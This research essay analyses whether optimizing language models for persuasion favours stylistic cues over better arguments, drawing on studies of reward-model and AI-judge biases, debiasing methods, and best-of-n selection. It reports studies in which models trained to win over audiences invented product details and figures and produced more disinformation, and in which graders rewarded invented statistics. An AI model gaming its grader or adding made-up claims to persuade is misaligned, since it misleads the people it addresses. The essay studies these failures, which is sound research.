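Some tests of confidence bias vary correctness along with confident tone. A sample item in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs a plain, correct answer about what happens to hair and nails after death with the false claim that "it is an indisputable fact" that they keep growing. A judge with the relevant knowledge can choose correctly even if it favors emphatic wording. Such items test whether confident tone can outweigh that knowledge, but they are a poor measure of how much the tone adds when the judge is unsure.

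### Polished prose

Tests of fluency are less direct, because researchers usually vary jargon, layout or length rather than how easy a text is to read. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, simple language did not reliably change how often crowdworkers marked answers as false, and complex answers got slightly higher overall ratings. The training in Wen and colleagues' study made programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program had to rely on their own simple tests, which the program often passed.

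Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or the use of lists. Three people compared each pair of versions, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges. Across all the features, the models' choices differed from people's in 39.4% of cases. On jargon, the reward models' choices differed more than half the time, because they picked the jargon-heavy version much more often than people did. On lists, they differed in only about 15% of cases.

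The preference for jargon may come from a slight bias in the training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a bonus of 0.18 points. Even a bonus that small can decide which answer scores higher when the two are otherwise nearly identical. How often a feature decides the comparison is therefore a poor guide to how many points it adds.

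Graders also differ from one another. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases automatically, lists tendencies in language models towards both sophisticated wording and simple, clear explanations. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges on answers padded with filler. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, where positive values mean a preference for the longer answer. But when the shorter answer left out useful content, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

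For a machine, the closest equivalent of fluency may be how predictable a text is. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models scored texts differently when one language model found them more predictable than others did. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. But this comparison removed the predictability that all the language models share, which is probably the part most like ordinary readability. The result suggests that reward models respond to the styles of particular language models, but it does not show whether they favour fluent prose in general.

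### Exact figures

No published test appears to change only the precision of a number and measure how a grader responds. The nearest tests concern what *OffsetBias* (2024) calls "concreteness bias", a tendency to find answers more credible when they contain specific details such as citations, numbers or complex terms. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes a similar category in its set of test questions, which *BiasReducer* (2026) uses to evaluate a new correction for reward models. A grader that does badly on these questions might be responding to a technical term rather than a number. And if the more concrete answer includes a number that the other lacks, it makes an additional claim, so the two answers differ in more than precision.

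The evidence on whether graders reward detail in general is contradictory. *BiasScope* lists a preference for specific information even when general information would be more useful. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models often scored answers with many vague claims above answers with a few specific ones, and that their preferences differed from people's on more than half of these pairs. Most of the questions were about research on language technology, where vagueness is a clear fault. The vague answers also covered more points, so the models may have been rewarding breadth.

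In one example from Wen and colleagues, a trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The human grader agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. The untrained model had defended the same wrong answer without any figures, so the example shows the appeal of including numbers at all, and a rounder figure might have worked just as well.

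### Removing the biases

Training a reward model on pairs in which only the worse answer has a certain feature, such as jargon, can reduce its bias toward that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by taking answers that both lacked the feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. On average, training on these pairs reduced the model's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering its scores on a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the original model had already matched people's preferences fairly well.

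Fein and colleagues instead changed how an existing model calculates its scores. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for the same answers without hedges. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along that direction:

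corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component. The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, while their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The models still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but they now scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The models therefore seem to contain some information about when doubt is justified, which the bias had hidden.

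Another of their experiments shows that the strength of a correction matters. They attached a rating of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether a reward model gave its highest score to high confidence mainly when it had the answer right. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 before correction to 0.39 with α = 1, but fell to 0.01 with α = 1.5. For another, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with α = 0.5, but fell to 0.10 with α = 1. A developer would have to tune the correction for each model.

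Correcting one bias can also create another. Developers of several newer reward models chose training data to remove a preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models now penalized long answers so much that they preferred short, wrong ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing length could make answers sound more confident, because deleting hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer. It did not test this directly, and its experiments used only one data set and one reward model.

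Fein and colleagues tested public reward models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions with known answers. The reward models that companies use to train leading chatbots may behave differently. Corrections are also harder to evaluate for political arguments, because there is often no known answer to show whether a hedge was justified.

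## Would an optimizer find the cues before better arguments?

An optimizer that scores messages by how much they change people's beliefs would probably not find the cues first. Picking the best message improves whatever varies most between the candidates, and a language model's replies probably differ more in what they claim than in how fluent or confident they sound. A grader biased towards style could reverse this. Optimization could also produce more claims before it produces better ones. Researchers have trained several models to persuade, but nobody seems to have measured whether the training made the models' writing more fluent, confident or precise.

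### Five assumptions

The idea that an optimizer would find the cues first depends on five assumptions:

1. A writer can vary the cues without changing the content.
2. Stronger cues raise a message's score.
3. The increase is large enough to show above the noise in readers' answers.
4. The candidate messages differ in their cues.
5. Better arguments are harder to find than stronger cues.

Writers can vary the cues fairly freely. A more confident tone or an extra decimal place changes a claim slightly, but a writer can add either without new evidence.

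Whether stronger cues raise the score depends on the cue and the rater. Among people, confident wording made restaurant reviews more persuasive by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Precise figures helped sellers but hurt health campaigns, and smooth text helped mainly when shown beside clumsier text. Other changes of tone may add little. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, among 955 participants, a human-like conversational tone made no significant difference when a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs.

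### How many readers it takes

The smaller an effect is, the more readers an experimenter needs to detect it:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 is the cut-off for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| Comparison | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Legible instead of faint colour | 0.13 | 930 |
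| Certain instead of unsure review by an expert | 0.28 | 200 |
| AI arguing with instead of without evidence | 0.29 | 185 |
| Adviser who is 95% instead of 30% sure, with no feedback | 0.50 | 63 |

The figure for evidence comes from the experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reduced conspiracy beliefs by an estimated 7.17 points less when it had to argue without evidence. To convert this to d, the table uses a standard deviation of 24.6 points, from people's ratings after the standard conversation. The standard deviation of their ratings beforehand was artificially small, at 15.6 points, because the researchers kept only people who started at 50 or above. Using it would give d = 0.46 and 74 people per group.

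Costello and colleagues also adjusted for each person's initial rating, which removes some of the noise. Their margin of error implies an effective standard deviation of about 21 points, so detecting the effect of removing evidence from a conversation would take about 135 people per group. That makes it about as hard to detect as the effect of changing how sure a restaurant reviewer sounds. Evidence and certainty may not matter equally, though, because a conspiracy theory someone already believes is probably harder to shift than their opinion of an unfamiliar restaurant.

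By the same formula, the experiment on conversational tone could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.18 or more, assuming half the participants were assigned to each tone.

An optimizer does not have to meet a scientist's standard of proof, however. It can simply keep whichever of two versions has the higher average score. With n readers per version, the probability that this is the better version is

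Φ(d × √(n/2))

If one version is more persuasive by d = 0.13, it gets the higher average score 61% of the time with 10 readers per version and 82% of the time with 100. A reliable experiment needs far more readers, 930 per version. Picking the worse version also loses little, because the two are almost equally persuasive.

An optimizer can also pool what it learns from many different messages. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. If half of those had contained some feature, such as a hedge in the first reply, a simple comparison could have reliably detected an effect as small as d = 0.024. Noise that would seriously hinder a charity testing two leaflets is therefore much less of an obstacle for a company that can learn from millions of conversations.

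Rare actions are harder to optimize for than opinions. If 5% of readers sign a petition and a more confident version raises this to 5.5%, an experimenter needs about 31,000 readers per version to detect the difference reliably.

However, noise makes a gain of d = 0.13 equally hard to detect whether it comes from a better argument or a better font, so it doesn't make an optimizer more likely to find cues than arguments.

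### Picking the best of twelve

Suppose a model writes 12 candidate messages and an optimizer keeps the most persuasive one. For simplicity, assume that each message's persuasiveness is the sum of a style part and a content part, that the two parts are independent and each follows a bell curve, and that the optimizer measures the total without error.

The highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Style and content share this improvement in proportion to their variances, so

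gain in part j = 1.63 × σⱼ² / σ_total

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of that part across the candidates, and σ_total is the standard deviation of the whole, or √(σ_style² + σ_content²). If style has a spread of 0.1 and content a spread of 0.3, the total spread is 0.316. The winning message then gains 0.05 from style and 0.46 from content, in the same units as d. Content varies three times as much as style but gains nine times as much, because the formula squares the spread.

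Earlier results make these spreads plausible. If wording that expresses certainty adds 0.19 and half the candidates use it, the spread due to certainty is 0.19 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.1. For content, suppose half the candidates have strong arguments instead of weak ones and, independently, half have more evidence. O'Keefe and Hoeken's averages of 0.39 and 0.46 then give a combined spread of 0.30.

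That is probably too generous to content, because 12 replies from one model will rarely differ as much as the strong and terrible arguments in psychology experiments. Nobody seems to have measured the real spreads, and the result depends on them:

| Situation | Spread of style | Spread of content | Gain from style | Gain from content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content varies more | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
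| Both vary equally | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nearly every candidate sounds sure | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| The candidates use much the same arguments | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

In the last situation, the optimizer does improve style first. This could happen if a developer gives the model a fixed list of talking points and asks it only to reword them.

Adding noise to the scores shrinks both gains by the same proportion. With one reader per candidate, the gains in the first row fall to about 0.016 for style and 0.14 for content, so content still gains nine times as much. Noise like this may be one reason Hackenburg and colleagues' models did not become more persuasive by imitating successful conversations. Each conversation was counted as successful based on one person's answers, and that person might have changed their mind anyway.

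The formula also helps explain why selecting replies improved open models more than commercial ones. For open models, Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model chose from 12 candidate replies per turn and added 2.32 points. In the last of their three experiments, it chose from 20 replies by commercial models and added 0.80 points, although the best of 20 should be further above average (at 1.87 standard deviations) than the best of 12. If the reward model was equally accurate for both kinds of model, the commercial models' replies varied about 30% as much in persuasiveness as the open models' replies.

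### Where models start

An optimizer can't increase a cue that is already at its maximum. If a model writes 12 replies about school meals, all 12 will probably be easy to read, so fluency would vary little between them. Experiments on repetition and photos suggest that ease adds less to belief when everything a person sees is equally easy to process. There may also be few hedges to remove, since the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with champion debaters used fewer of them than people did.

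Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) describe this starting point in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They simulated conversations between five models and users who wanted information or advice on marketing, politics or mental health, or explanations of everyday things. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, even though the models had not been instructed to persuade.

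| Technique | Models' replies | Popular Reddit comments on the same topics |
|---|---|---|
| Any technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Appeal to logic | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing (presenting a matter in a certain light) | 34.3% | 4.9% |

When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, appeals to logic rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. Invitations to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%, which the researchers suggest may make the models more assertive. This hints that trying to persuade makes models sound surer, but the evidence comes from a change of prompt, not optimization. The audit did not measure fluency, expressed confidence or the precision of numbers.

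These results suggest that models give reasons without an optimizer, but they don't show whether the reasons are good. A reply that compares similar schools with and without meals counts as an appeal to logic, but so does one that just asserts that hungry children skip lessons. An optimizer could therefore still have plenty of room to improve the content of replies.

The models also differed in the appeals they used. Claude Sonnet 4 appealed to logic 9.2 points more often than the overall rate, while Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11.1 points more often. Collecting candidates from several models or prompts would give an optimizer more variation in style than sampling one model repeatedly.

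Cues also run out sooner than content does. After deleting every hedge, a writer can still nearly always add another claim or try another argument. Even if an optimizer began with the cues, most of its later gains would probably have to come from something else.

### When the grader overweights style

All these calculations assume that the optimizer measures real persuasion. Suppose instead that a grader gives style w times the weight it deserves. The real gains then become

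style: 1.63 × wσ_style² / √(w²σ_style² + σ_content²)

content: 1.63 × σ_content² / √(w²σ_style² + σ_content²)

With the original spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, different weights give these results:

| Weight on style | Real gain from style | Real gain from content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Style overtakes content when the weight exceeds 9, and the messages become less persuasive overall. With a weight of 10, the total real gain is about 0.3 instead of 0.5, because the optimizer often picks a message with the right tone over one with good content.

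A weight of 10 may be plausible for hedging. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored plain replies 5.89 points above hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the human choices it learned from correspond to a difference of only about 0.12 points, roughly one-fiftieth as large. This comparison is very rough because the two figures come from very different texts.

Even a severe penalty for hedging has no effect if none of the candidate replies hedge. The penalty matters most on questions where the evidence is weak and an honest model would express doubt in some of its replies. The optimizer would tend to discard those replies, leaving readers with the more confident ones.

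A grader could also be biased towards something other than style, such as length or detail. It would then push the optimizer towards longer or more detailed replies, whether or not people found them convincing.

### More claims instead of better ones

For a person, finding better arguments is harder than sounding more confident, because it takes research and thought. The difference is smaller for a language model, which has already learned many arguments from its training text. When it writes 12 replies about school meals, it is likely to use somewhat different arguments each time, and an optimizer can keep the most convincing set without understanding the arguments.

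This process finds arguments that persuade, which are not always sound. In the Dutch experiment on a graduation exam, only two of the 302 thoughts that students listed were about weaknesses in the evidence. An optimizer scored by readers like these would gain almost nothing by citing a study that rules out other explanations. This is one reason sound arguments are hard to find. Another is that trying different wordings can't show whether school meals improve attendance.

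Adding claims is much easier. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the newer version of GPT-4o a single instruction to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. The model did not need to work out which claims were relevant or even true.

Across all the models, this prompt added 2.29 points to the persuasive effect. If the standard deviation is 25, that is about d = 0.09, or half the average effect of confident wording on readers of the restaurant review. But the comparison puts claims at a disadvantage, because people probably hold firmer opinions about immigration than about a restaurant they have never visited. A fair comparison would need to vary confident wording and the number of claims in the same political conversation, and nobody seems to have done that.

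The results of selecting replies don't suggest that an optimizer would only add claims. For commercial models, the replies chosen by the reward model added just 0.32 claims per conversation. At an estimated 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.1 of the 0.80 points gained. The number of claims also explained only a small part of the gain for open models. The reward model must have selected mostly for something else, possibly more relevant claims, clearer explanations or a more confident tone.

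The reward model could also choose only among candidates from the same prompt at each turn, so it could not, for example, switch from storytelling to presenting evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a reward model choosing between prompts would do better. It could also increase the number of claims much more easily.

Claims might be less useful to an optimizer rewarded for getting people to act. In their later paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. An optimizer rewarded for signatures on a petition might produce quite different messages from one rewarded for changing opinions.

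### Training against simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini chose between them 20 times, each time playing a different person. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most simulated people preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the reasons they gave for their choices.

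The table shows some results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o judged which messages contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
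| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The gains were modest, perhaps partly because the better of two candidates averages only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.63 for the best of 12. Most of the problems that El and Zou measured became more common, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. Only disinformation in Llama's social media posts became less common.

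El and Zou checked the simulated customers against real people in only one task, sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost the same as the simulated win rate. That corresponds to about d = 0.22 if the preference reflects a difference between two normal distributions. But people saw the two pitches side by side, which makes a difference in style easier to notice than it would be for a customer who sees only one.

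Dishonesty explains little of the improvement in sales. Even if every pitch with misrepresentation had won its comparison, this would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points Llama's win rate gained. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the misrepresentation, the rest must have come from something else, such as appealing true claims or a better style. El and Zou also checked for populism and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, but not for fluency or confidence.

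El and Zou's examples mostly show models adding claims. The untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning its material. One trained version added "high-quality materials", and another called the case silicone, which was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, a trained model changed the article's figure of at least 78 deaths to 80, so the invented number was rounder than the true one. El and Zou chose these examples to illustrate dishonesty, so the examples cannot show how often training changed style instead.

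### Reinforcement learning

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to argue for claims taken from online debates and other persuasive writing. The reward was how far a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved towards the small model's side on a seven-point scale. The larger model was the only audience, but 45 people reviewed conversations to check whether its position changed in reasonable ways.

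The table shows how far the small model moved each audience over three rounds of argument. Cheng and You tried two training methods, and the last column gives the better result.

| Audience | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The small model also became more persuasive to models it had not trained against, so it had learned more than the quirks of one audience. But language models share some biases, such as one against hedging, so this doesn't show that people would find it more persuasive. The choice of audience mattered more than the training. Before any training, a single message from the small model moved Mistral by 1.21 points and did not move Llama at all.

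Cheng and You found that the most common strategies across the models they tested were appeals to evidence, credibility and impact. They also report, with examples, that the trained model gave more information and "more calibration". If calibration here means admitting uncertainty, training may have made the model sound less certain, which is the opposite of what the cues-first argument implies. But they did not measure tone or fluency, and their examples are not enough to settle the question.

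Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion offer a better chance of settling the question, because they trained their reward model on changes in people's opinions rather than on a simulated audience. Their research materials are public, and if these include the full conversations, other researchers could compare replies written with and without the reward model by counting hedges and exact figures and measuring how easy the text is to read.
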